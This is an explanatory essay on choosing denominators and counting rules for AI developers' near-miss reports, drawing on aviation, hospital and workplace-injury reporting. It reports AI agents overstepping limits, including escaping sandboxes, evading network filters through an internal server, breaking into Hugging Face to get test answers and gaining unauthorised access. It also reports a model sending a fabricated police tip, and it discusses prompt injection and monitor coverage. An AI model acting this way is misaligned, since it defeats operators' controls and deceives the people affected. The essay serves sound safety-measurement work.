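# Choosing denominators for near-miss counts at AI developers

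## What a near miss at an AI developer is, and why the count alone says little

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a harmful incident but did not. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses to look for danger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that no comparable system is widely used for AI. AI developers nevertheless count such events, and some of their counts became public in 2026. Most of these counts concern AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

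To interpret a near-miss count, one divides it by a measure of activity, called the denominator. The result is a rate, such as 12 reports per 1,000 staff. The denominator usually represents exposure, the amount of activity in which a near miss could have happened. An AI developer could use its staff, training runs, compute (amount of calculation), releases, hours of evaluation, or agent actions. These grow at very different speeds, so the choice can determine whether the rate rises or falls.

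In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported the largest count so far. Unnamed sources told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. In each, one of the companies' most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, hijacking a website, or escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment).

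The sources didn't give enough detail to tell whether that is many or few. The total covers two companies over "recent months", and it mixes internal testing with real-world use and successful attempts with failed ones. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Mills's sources also said that AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be one in ten runs if there were 200,000 runs, but one in 250 if there were 5 million. Neither rate is quite valid, because some of the incidents happened outside tests.

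The same article gives one figure with a denominator. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, but these were adversarial experiments with tasks the model could not solve without escaping. That rate applies only to those tests, so multiplying it by all the runs Anthropic conducts would give a meaningless number.

### The definitions of October 2026

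A few weeks later, on 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US government, explains that a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term reflects no judgement about how capable the systems are.

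The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit or implicit measures that set the scope of the task or keep humans in oversight of it. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act that way. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

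These definitions don't require harm, and a control incident may or may not affect an outside party. Some events that would ordinarily be called near misses therefore count as incidents. For example, on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got around network filters and reached a public chatbot outside the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. It did this by sending its queries through an internal server that looks up internet addresses. If no harm followed, the event was a near miss in the ordinary sense. Under the agencies' wording it looks like a full control incident, since the model defeated a control without being told to. Their near-miss category would cover events such as an attempt that the filters stopped but might easily have let through.

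Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether they include near misses. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, which excludes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts a "near harm event" as an incident. California's law SB 53 is mostly about realised harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems.

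The October definitions reduce that problem but don't solve it. Applying "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" takes judgement, and NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, leaving common severity scores to future work. Two developers could therefore follow the practices faithfully and still get different counts from identical logs.

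The word "uninstructed" also excludes a class of events. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't count them as the primary cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to learn how often agents depart from their mandate of their own accord. But it leaves a real gap in a count of everything that nearly went wrong with agents, and the gap is largest at a developer whose agents spend their time reading the open web.

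The definitions will probably spread beyond the agencies' intended audience. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. They note that the agencies also ask developers to voluntarily share near-miss information with NIST and the NSA.

### Where counts come from

A developer can learn of a near miss in three ways, and each produces a different kind of count.

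A near-miss report is distinct from the near miss itself, because it exists only if a staff member chooses to file it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed the six incidents on 16 September 2026. Such a process can raise the number of reports within weeks even if the agents' behavior doesn't change. Voluntary reports may not support a rate at all.

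A near miss may come to light through a monitor alert, which is a case that automated software flags while reviewing what an agent did. In the episode of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run went on for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The number of alerts depends on how much activity the software reviews and how suspicious something must look to be flagged. Some alerts are false, so someone has to sort them before they can be used to count near misses.

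The third way is a retrospective search, in which a company scans stored records for events that nobody flagged at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company's review covers "petabytes of agent activity logs". The number of events a search finds depends on how much of the record the company kept and how long it searches, which is one reason Mills's sources expected their total to grow.

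Later searches can also add events to the count for an earlier period. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the event went undetected for 72 days, as TechRadar's contributor notes. A summer count made at the end of August would have missed it, but one made in October could include it. Anyone comparing two periods therefore needs to know whether the developer dates events by when they happened or when they were found, and how long the search continued after each period.

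The sum of the three counts can include the same event three times, because one event can set off an alert, lead an engineer to file a report, and turn up in a search six weeks later.

### What makes several events one near miss

Before dividing a near-miss count by anything, a developer needs a rule for when several events count as one near miss. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board, could be recorded as one event or as hundreds. OpenAI also found 53 instances in which user-provided images ended up on image-hosting sites. If one fault caused them all, the count is 1 when grouped by fault and 53 when each posting is counted. Changing the rule between two years could alter the count enough to hide any real change in safety.

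Sidhu and colleagues also regard it as unsettled when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The October definitions help with part of this by defining a control incident as an occurrence involving "one or more" agents, so a swarm acting together can count as one incident. They don't cover the case where the same misconfigured test lets one agent out on Monday and another on Thursday. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026, and their recommendations included consistent terminology for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

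One workable rule is to group events by cause. All events that result from one fault before the developer fixes it count as one near miss, and the record notes how many agents took part. If the same failure recurs after the fix, it counts as a new near miss. This rule suits a developer that wants to know how often its controls have flaws. However, engineers may disagree about whether two escapes had the same cause, and a fault that stays unfixed for a year counts as one near miss however often agents exploit it.

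The alternative is to count the trajectories that contain at least one near miss. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task. With this method, the developer doesn't have to determine what caused the near misses, but one bad configuration can add hundreds to the total in an afternoon.

The counting rule has to fit the denominator. A count of trajectories that contain a near miss is naturally divided by the total number of trajectories, giving a share that cannot exceed 100 percent. If near misses are grouped by cause and divided by the same total, the rate will drift down as volume grows, simply because a single fault affects more trajectories but still counts once.

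### Four factors behind a count

With a definition and a counting rule in place, a simple product describes how many near misses a developer should expect to have on record:

**expected count = exposure × near misses per unit of exposure × chance of being noticed × chance of being recorded**

Exposure is the amount of activity, measured as the number of tests the developer ran or the number of actions its agents took. An agent action is one step that does something outside the model, such as running a command or sending a web request.

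The hazard of the work is the number of near misses per unit of exposure. It depends on what the models tend to do, what the developer asks of them, and how well the controls work. A shift from easy tests to hard ones can raise it even if the models stay the same.

The chance that a near miss is noticed depends first on coverage, the share of activity that monitors or searches reached. If monitors cover 60 percent of activity and detect half of the near misses within it, they detect 30 percent of all near misses. People notice some of the rest. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and others in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A count from monitors alone would have missed those incidents, and the study could not include any that nobody noticed.

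Finally, the count depends on the chance that someone records a near miss. An engineer who sees the sandbox block an agent's forbidden command may go back to work without reporting it. Fear of blame, a long form or a busy week before a release can lower this chance, and a new reporting channel can raise it.

Because the four factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected count. This ambiguity is the basis of the argument in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* by Michael Santoro (2026), a professor of management at Santa Clara University. If reported AI harms double in a year, he reasons, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. These explanations correspond to the four factors. Each calls for a different response, and the count alone doesn't show which is correct.

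Santoro cites self-driving cars as a field that has solved the problem of choosing a denominator, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. His hardest case is medicine, where one could divide the same harms by the number of AI outputs, clinical decisions the AI assisted, or patient encounters in which it was active, and get three different rates.

He is right that the count alone cannot separate the explanations, but a denominator by itself separates fewer of them than his essay suggests. Dividing by exposure removes exposure. What remains is the product of the other three factors:

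**count ÷ exposure = near misses per unit of exposure × chance of being noticed × chance of being recorded**

A fall in this rate may mean safer work, but it may equally mean that monitors cover a smaller share of the activity or that staff have stopped filing reports. Crashes per mile mostly avoid this problem because a crash is hard to overlook and the law often requires a report, whereas an agent's blocked attempt to leave a sandbox can easily go unnoticed.

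### A test for denominators

If the quantity of interest stays the same, a near-miss count should rise in proportion to its denominator. Suppose a developer wants to know how hazardous its tests are. If it runs twice as many tests, with the same mix of tests, the same models and the same monitoring, it should see about twice as many near misses, so the number of evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a single test task) is a good denominator. Headcount is a poor denominator for measuring hazard because, if the developer doubled its staff by hiring salespeople while its agents did the same work as before, reports per employee would drop by half even though the work was no safer.

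The right denominator depends on what one wants to measure, which for near-miss reports is commonly either how hazardous the work is or how readily people report what they see. For readiness to report, the ideal denominator would be the number of near misses that staff noticed, but nobody knows that number because unreported near misses leave no record. Headcount is a rough substitute that works to the extent that each employee comes across about as many near misses as before.

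A rise in reports per employee can be good news, because people are speaking up, but a rise in near misses per test is bad news. If a developer publishes a single rising number without saying what it is meant to measure, readers can interpret it as good or bad news.

### A fictional developer

At an invented company, staff filed 120 near-miss reports in year 1 and 160 in year 2, under the same definition and counting rule. The company doubled its staff between those years, but its training runs rose only from 200 to 220. A training run is one continuous process of training a model, whether for a short experiment or to build a flagship model. One unit of compute is the amount the company used in year 1.

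| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Rate in year 1 | Rate in year 2 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 120 per 1,000 staff | 80 per 1,000 staff | −33% |
| Training runs | 200 | 220 | 0.60 per run | 0.73 per run | +21% |
| Compute | 1 unit | 5 units | 120 per unit | 32 per unit | −73% |
| Evaluation hours | 50,000 | 400,000 | 2.4 per 1,000 hours | 0.4 per 1,000 hours | −83% |
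| Releases | 4 | 9 | 30 per release | 17.8 per release | −41% |
| Agent actions | 1 billion | 20 billion | 120 per billion | 8 per billion | −93% |

Reports rose by a third, but only one of the six rates rose, by 21 percent. The other five fell by 33 to 93 percent, so a press office that chose the denominator afterward could announce a 93 percent reduction. A rate falls whenever its denominator grows faster than the count, and of the six denominators only the number of training runs grew by less than a third. At a company that is expanding quickly, nearly everything grows by more than that, so most of the available rates will fall even if nothing has improved.

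The test for a denominator is to predict the number of reports in year 2 by assuming that reports grew in proportion to the quantity in each row. The prediction is 2,400 reports using agent actions and 132 using training runs. The actual number was 160, far below the first prediction and somewhat above the second.

The size of a change matters because counts also vary by chance. If near misses occur independently of one another, a count of 120 will typically vary by about 11 in either direction (the square root of 120). On that assumption, the 95 percent interval around the 21 percent rise per training run goes from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 54 percent, so the only increase in the table could be noise. The falls in the rates per unit of compute, per evaluation hour and per agent action are much too large to be noise, but readers can't tell from their size what caused them.

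Two possible histories of the company show why, using invented values for the factors that nobody observed. Suppose that in year 1 there is one near miss per million agent actions, or 1,000 in total. Staff notice 40 percent of them and report 30 percent of those, which gives the 120 reports. In the first history, the hazard stays the same in year 2, so 20 billion actions bring 20,000 near misses. Staff can no longer keep up, so they notice 4 percent and report 20 percent of those, which gives 160 reports. In the second history, staff notice and report near misses at the same rates as in year 1, but better controls have cut the hazard to one near miss per 15 million actions. That gives about 1,333 near misses and again 160 reports.

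The rate per agent action falls by 93 percent in both histories. In one, the company has become fifteen times safer per action. In the other, near misses are twenty times as numerous as before, and nearly all of them go unnoticed. The company can't tell which history it is in from the reports alone, but it could find out by drawing 100 million agent actions at random from its year 2 records and examining them thoroughly. It would find about 7 near misses if it had become safer, and about 100 if most were going unnoticed.

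## Whether voluntary near-miss reports can be turned into a rate

Some specialists object to calculating a rate from voluntary reports, whatever the denominator. People choose which near misses to report, and the share they report varies with time, place and management. Dividing by exposure doesn't remove that share from the four-factor product, so the rate alone measures neither the hazard nor the willingness to report.

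The argument depends on the claim that staff report a changing share of near misses. If they always reported one in ten, a doubling of reports per test would mean that near misses per test had doubled too, and nobody would need to know the share to follow the trend. The trend misleads only when the share changes, and aviation has half a century of evidence on how much it can change.

### Fifty years of voluntary reports in aviation

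The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others about situations they thought unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, funds it, and NASA has run it since 1976. People who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

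The FAA advises that ASRS reports are generally unsuitable for estimating trends or the distribution of incidents. Some people don't know the system exists, motives for reporting differ considerably between groups, and people consider how serious an event seemed before they report it. The FAA does recommend the reports for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that voluntary reports can't support statistically valid measures of safety because they are a nonprobability sample, which means that nobody knows how likely any given event is to be reported.

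The history of the system shows that the number of reports can change greatly for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1975 the FAA tried collecting reports itself. It received none in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and the airline pilots' union argued that the regulator could not be the recipient. After NASA took over, it received about 400 reports a month, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, a 22-fold increase that no plausible growth in flying explains. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in how reports reach NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing to the US budget office, NASA expected 107,100 of 126,000 ASRS reports a year to come through airlines, which forward reports that their staff have already filed with them.

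A new reporting channel can also draw reports away from an old one. Air traffic controllers sent 1,689 reports directly to ASRS in 2006 but only 56 in 2011, a fall of 97 percent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA had introduced a separate program for controllers, which received 7,826 reports in 2011, so the drop doesn't show that their work became safer. ASRS's director, Linda Connell, told the Flight Safety Foundation that her team never knew why some controllers still used ASRS. They might not have heard of the new program, or they might have had something they didn't want to raise there.

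A denominator helps correct for changes in activity. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 percent that NASA attributes to the pandemic's effect on operations. Dividing by the number of flights would remove much of that fall. It would not correct for changes in reporting caused by a new channel, an offer of immunity or a loss of trust.

Counting entries in the public ASRS database adds a further distortion, because the count depends on analysts' choices as well as reporters'. Analysts select the reports that deserve detailed study, and fewer than 20 percent enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also combines several reports of the same event into one record.

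### How large a share people report

The objection is much weaker where people report nearly everything. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite Dolbeer's estimate that 91 percent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that other sources had also reported.

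The share reported seems to be lower for level busts, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude. In the early 2000s a manager at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, told Learmount of the news site FlightGlobal that a rise in reports owed more to growing confidence in the reporting system than to more level busts. He also said data from a few airlines suggested the true number could be up to three times the reported one, which would mean people reported as few as a third of these events.

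Voluntary reporting is probably less complete in hospitals. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) cites estimates that voluntary systems capture as few as 5 to 10 percent of patient safety incidents and that near misses are especially underrepresented. Fear, workload and local culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm.

These shares determine how misleading a rate can be. If staff report 5 percent of events and a campaign raises that to 10 percent, the rate doubles with no change in safety. If they already report 91 percent, perfect reporting would raise the rate by only a tenth. Wildlife strikes per 100,000 flights could therefore be a reasonable measure of hazard, but near misses per 1,000 hospital patients could not. An agent's blocked attempt to leave a sandbox is easy to miss or ignore, so it is more like a medication error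 that a nurse catches in time than a bird strike.

### The rates that hospitals calculate

Even so, hospitals divide incidents by exposure, usually measured in patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day). They already monitor falls and infections per 1,000 patient-days. As'ad, who works for a Saudi hospital group, extends the practice to near misses in a three-level framework called NM³. The framework combines rates with other evidence so that managers don't mistake more reporting for less safety.

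The first level covers the whole hospital. Staff classify events by standard definitions and calculate two figures:

**near-miss rate = near misses ÷ patient-days × 1,000**

**near-miss-to-harm ratio = reported near misses ÷ reported harmful incidents**

Managers plot the rate on a control chart, which marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. Reports often vary more than a simple model of chance predicts, for instance because they arrive in clusters. The framework then widens the range to avoid false alarms.

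The second level gives each kind of work its own denominator:

**domain rate = near misses in the domain ÷ exposure in the domain × a constant**

Intensive care calculates its rate per 1,000 of its own patient-days, the pharmacy per 10,000 doses, the laboratory per 1,000 specimens, the transfusion service per 1,000 units of blood, and surgery per 1,000 procedures. Managers track each unit's rate over time and don't rank units against one another. When monthly counts are too small to give a stable rate, managers combine them into quarters.

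At the third level, staff score each near miss by the worst outcome that could reasonably have followed, and the Near Miss Index is the sum of these scores. Two "learning yields" track the hospital's response. The first is the number of corrective actions in place within 90 days divided by the number of near misses. The second is the number of actions still in place at 180 days divided by the number implemented.

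As'ad illustrates the calculations with an invented quarter at a hospital with 50,000 patient-days, 50 reported harmful incidents and 10 reported near misses. Five of the near misses are minor (1 point each), three are moderate (2 points each), one is major (3 points) and one is catastrophic (5 points).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 50 ÷ 50,000 × 1,000 | 1.0 per 1,000 patient-days |
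| Near-miss rate | 10 ÷ 50,000 × 1,000 | 0.2 per 1,000 patient-days |
| Near-miss-to-harm ratio | 10 ÷ 50 | 0.2 |
| Near Miss Index | 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 5 | 19 |
| Learning yield at 90 days | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Learning yield at 180 days | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |

The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimates that near misses are 7 to 100 times as frequent as harmful events, drawing on studies in several fields that go back to 1931. At that ratio, a hospital with 50 harmful incidents would have 350 to 5,000 near misses. If staff reported 10, they reported between 0.2 and 3 percent of the total.

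The example also shows how little ten reports in a quarter can reveal. If the long-run average is ten, any quarterly count from 1 to 19 falls within the three-standard-deviation limits of a standard control chart, so reports could almost double without triggering a signal. As'ad recommends the third level for organisations with at least several dozen near-miss reports per quarter, and the invented hospital has too few.

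Two of the measures have denominator problems. The Near Miss Index isn't divided by anything, so a hospital that doubles in size with no change in safety or reporting can expect its index to double. The 90-day learning yield can fall when staff report more near misses. If they reported 20 instead of 10 and the hospital still completed three corrective actions, the yield would drop from 30 to 15 percent. An AI developer that copied this measure could penalise teams for reporting.

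### Why the framework reads near misses beside harm and culture

As'ad compares the near-miss rate with harm rates, total reporting volume and staff surveys on safety culture to tell whether safety or reporting has changed. If near misses rise while harm falls or stays flat, staff are probably catching more errors and reporting them more openly. If near misses and total reports both rise, reporting may be improving while the hospital is also under growing strain, so managers should look at the most serious clusters.

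When near misses and harm fall together, As'ad treats the drop as a warning that staff may have stopped reporting, and recommends surveying them and checking whether the harm data are complete. This caution makes sense because harm figures may come from the same voluntary system, so a loss of trust would lower both. But it could also lead a hospital that has become safer to doubt its success, and only evidence from outside the reporting system could show whether safety has improved.

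The framework remains untested. As'ad built it from existing literature and calls for pilot studies. An AI developer would also find the comparison with harm hard to make, because serious harm is rare. The National Research Council notes that fatal aviation accidents are likewise too infrequent to give timely feedback on safety measures, and that nobody has shown that changes in the rates of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. Even a perfectly measured near-miss rate might therefore be a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

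The Institute of Medicine cites railway research in which near misses and damaging accidents had broadly similar patterns of causes. This supports studying near misses to find weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that halving near misses would halve accidents.

### Calling it a rate of reporting

One reply to the objection is to present the number as a rate of reporting and make no claim about hazard. That rate can still be informative. When the FAA's 1975 scheme received no reports in six months, aircraft were still flying and things were surely still going wrong, so the lack of reports pointed to a problem with the scheme. A developer whose reports stopped after a change of management would have similar reason for concern.

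The Institute of Medicine also sees value in the act of reporting, because each voluntary report can strengthen a person's trust in the system and gradually change how they behave at work. On this view, a hospital has reason to welcome more reports even before anyone analyses them.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret, however. A 20 percent rise in reports could still come from more near misses, whatever the rate is called. The new name is most useful over short periods in which the work hardly changes, such as the month before and the month after a company introduces a simpler form. AI developers replace their models and tests so often that their work is unlikely to stay the same for long.

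Reports can also be useful without a denominator. The Institute of Medicine recommends sorting large numbers of near misses by cause to decide what to fix first. This conflicts with the FAA's advice against using ASRS reports to determine distributions. People may report some causes more readily than others. For example, engineers might report every faulty network filter but few of their own configuration mistakes, which would make filters look like the main problem. A cause that appears often in the reports is worth investigating, but one that appears rarely may still be common if people are reluctant to admit it.

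### Estimating the events that nobody reported

A more ambitious approach is to use a second source of counts. Some airlines analyse data from their aircraft's flight recorders, which can cover every flight of a properly equipped plane whether or not the crew reports anything. The recorders don't show what the pilots intended, so crew reports remain useful. An AI developer's monitor alerts and staff reports are a similar pair of sources.

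Suppose one team at the fictional developer reports 40 near misses in a year. A monitor flags 100 near misses in the same work, and 20 events appear on both lists. Staff thus reported 20 of the monitor's 100 events, or one in five. If they also reported one in five of the events that the monitor missed, their 40 reports represent a fifth of the total:

**estimated total = reports × alerts ÷ matches = 40 × 100 ÷ 20 = 200**

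The two lists contain 120 different events, so the estimate implies that another 80 appeared on neither. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next.

The method can separate changes in hazard from changes in reporting. Suppose next year the team does the same amount of work and files 80 reports, the monitor again flags 100 near misses, and 40 appear in both. The estimated total is still 80 × 100 ÷ 40 = 200. Reports have doubled only because staff now report two near misses in five instead of one in five. The estimated total divided by exposure measures hazard. The share reported measures willingness to report, but it is a share of all near misses, including those that staff never noticed.

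The estimate requires real alerts and correct matching. If 30 of the first year's alerts were false and staff had reported none of them, only 70 were real and the total falls to 140. If reviewers miss five of the 20 matches because the report and the alert describe the same event differently, the total rises to 267. Even with perfect records, the 95 percent interval due to chance is roughly 145 to 255.

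The two sources must also be independent, meaning staff are as likely to report an event the monitor flagged as one it missed. This assumption can easily fail. SKYbrary's aviation safety entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many flight-data programs give crews incentives to write a report when the data trigger an alert. Suppose alerts prompted 10 of the team's 40 reports. Without prompting, there would have been 30 reports and 10 matches, giving an estimate of 300 events. The extra matches therefore made the original estimate a third too low.

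The opposite happens if engineers don't bother to report what the monitor has already caught. If they skipped 20 such events, the lists should have had 60 reports and 40 matches, which would have given an estimate of 150. The estimate of 200 is then a third too high.

Independence can fail even if staff and the monitor never influence each other, because some events are easier for both to notice. Suppose there were 400 near misses, 50 conspicuous and 350 subtle. Staff reported 30 of the conspicuous ones, the monitor flagged 30, and 18 were on both lists. Of the subtle ones, staff reported 10, the monitor flagged 70, and 2 were on both lists. These add up to the same 40 reports, 100 alerts and 20 matches, so the formula again gives 200, half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 50 (30 × 30 ÷ 18) and 350 (10 × 70 ÷ 2). But the estimate of 350 rests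 on only two matches, and one more or one fewer would change it greatly.

A second source can also have serious faults. NASA once surveyed pilots about the events they had experienced, and the National Research Council recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. Pilots seemed to round their answers. The Council also found that 20 pilots accounted for 497 of the 928 events reported on a question about landing while another aircraft was on the same runway.

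A random audit is a better second source than a monitor. Reviewers draw stored transcripts at random after the reporting period has closed, so the audit can't prompt staff to report an event, and subtle events are as likely to enter the sample as conspicuous ones. If the reviewers find 50 near misses and staff had reported five of them, staff report about 10 percent of near misses. The reviewers still have to recognise subtle near misses, and the company must have kept the transcripts. An audit can also take an enormous amount of work. At the fictional developer's assumed year 1 hazard of one near miss per million agent actions, finding 50 would mean examining about 50 million actions.

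## Dividing by staff headcount or hours worked

A reporting rate needs a denominator based on staff, which a company can measure in several ways. Headcount is the number of people it employs on a given date, however much each works. Full-time equivalents (FTE) count part-time jobs as fractions, so two half-time engineers add one to the FTE total but two to the headcount. Hours worked also reflect overtime, leave and staff who join partway through the year.

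These differences matter most at a company that is hiring fast. The fictional developer had 160 reports and 2,000 staff in year 2, or 80 reports per 1,000 staff. If 2,000 was the headcount on the last day of the year, and the company had grown steadily from 1,000 on the first day, it employed 1,500 people on average, and the rate would be 107 reports per 1,000 staff.

None of these measures accounts for what people do at work. Eligible reporters are the people who could see a near miss and report it. An engineer who reads agents' transcripts every day is eligible. A recruiter who never works with agents isn't, and neither is a contractor who watches agents all day but has no access to the reporting form.

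### The 200,000-hour convention for injuries

Safety managers in the United States already use a staff-based rate for workplace injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, calculates it like this:

**injury rate = recorded injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked by all employees**

One hundred people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 200,000 hours, so multiplying cases per hour by 200,000 gives the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. A warehouse with 9 cases in 570,000 hours has a rate of 9 × 200,000 ÷ 570,000, or about 3.2.

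Hours worked are a suitable denominator for injuries because the people who work the hours are the ones who get hurt. A warehouse worker could fall or strain their back during any hour on the floor, so twice as many hours of the same work should lead to about twice as many injuries. Many employers must also by law record any injury that needs more than first aid. They miss some cases, but this recording depends less on individual choice than voluntary near-miss reporting does.

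An AI developer could use the convention unchanged for injuries to electricians in its data centres. The convention is less suited to near misses involving its agents, which can run all weekend while nobody is at work. An agent could cause a near miss at three on a Sunday morning, when there may be no staff hours to divide by.

The same calculation can be used for near-miss reports. If the fictional developer's 1,000 staff each worked 2,000 hours in year 1, their 120 reports come to 12 per 200,000 hours. If they actually worked 2,500 hours each, the rate is 9.6. Salaried engineers rarely log their hours, so the company would have to estimate them, and an error of this size could shift the rate by a fifth. Average headcount or FTE is usually the safer choice.

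### What reports per person can measure

For reports that people file, the four-factor product reduces to two factors:

**reports per eligible reporter = near misses noticed per eligible reporter × share of those that they report**

The second factor is willingness to report. If the first factor holds steady, the rate rises and falls with this willingness. Monitor alerts don't belong in this calculation because nobody chose to file them.

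A company also has to decide which of its records count as reports, and OpenAI's new process produces several that could. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which a model's behaviour departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks, which are described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which are for complex cases, particularly those that involve other organisations, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on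 unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these.

This process produces at least two counts, flags and published reports, and only the flags measure willingness to report. Any employee can ask for a case to be made public, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The number of published reports per employee would therefore depend on both how willing staff are to speak up and how willing reviewers are to publish. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, one of which covers 27 altered summaries, and warned that they don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. Each report is meant to include how the problem was discovered, which should let readers separate the cases that a person flagged from those that software found.

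Fried and Sabin say that an employee whom the reviewers overrule can take the case to senior leadership. This appeal should not count as a second report. They also date the earliest of the six incidents to October, although OpenAI described all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so at least one seems to have come to light long after it happened. A reporting rate should therefore count reports by filing date and divide by the number of people who could have filed at that time.

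Flags don't capture everything staff raise, either. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, says that AI safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of research, product development and launches. Staff who are uncomfortable with that or think an issue needs more attention can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous line. A team that discusses a problem and fixes it the same afternoon may never file anything, so a team that handles near misses well can have a low rate.

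A low number of flags per employee can also come from a company whose executives ignore warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. They said the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives ignored them. Emails like these would not appear in a count of flags, and people who get no answer may also be slower to write the next time.

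Employees' willingness to speak up was tested again around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers dispute this, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They also warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

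If they were right, flags per eligible reporter should have dropped. But the new process had opened only about two weeks earlier, and a new channel normally brings in more reports. A flat rate from September to October could mean that neither event had an effect or that their effects cancelled out. OpenAI could learn more by comparing teams that worked closely with the three researchers to teams that didn't, since both groups had the same new form.

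### How hiring changes the rate

The fictional developer's rate fell from 120 to 80 reports per 1,000 staff. Splitting the staff into two groups suggests an explanation other than a serious loss of willingness to report.

| Group | Staff, year 1 | Reports, year 1 | Staff, year 2 | Reports, year 2 | Reports per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 500 | 110 | 600 | 132 | 220 in both years |
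| Other | 500 | 10 | 1,400 | 28 | 20 in both years |
| All staff | 1,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 160 | 120, then 80 |

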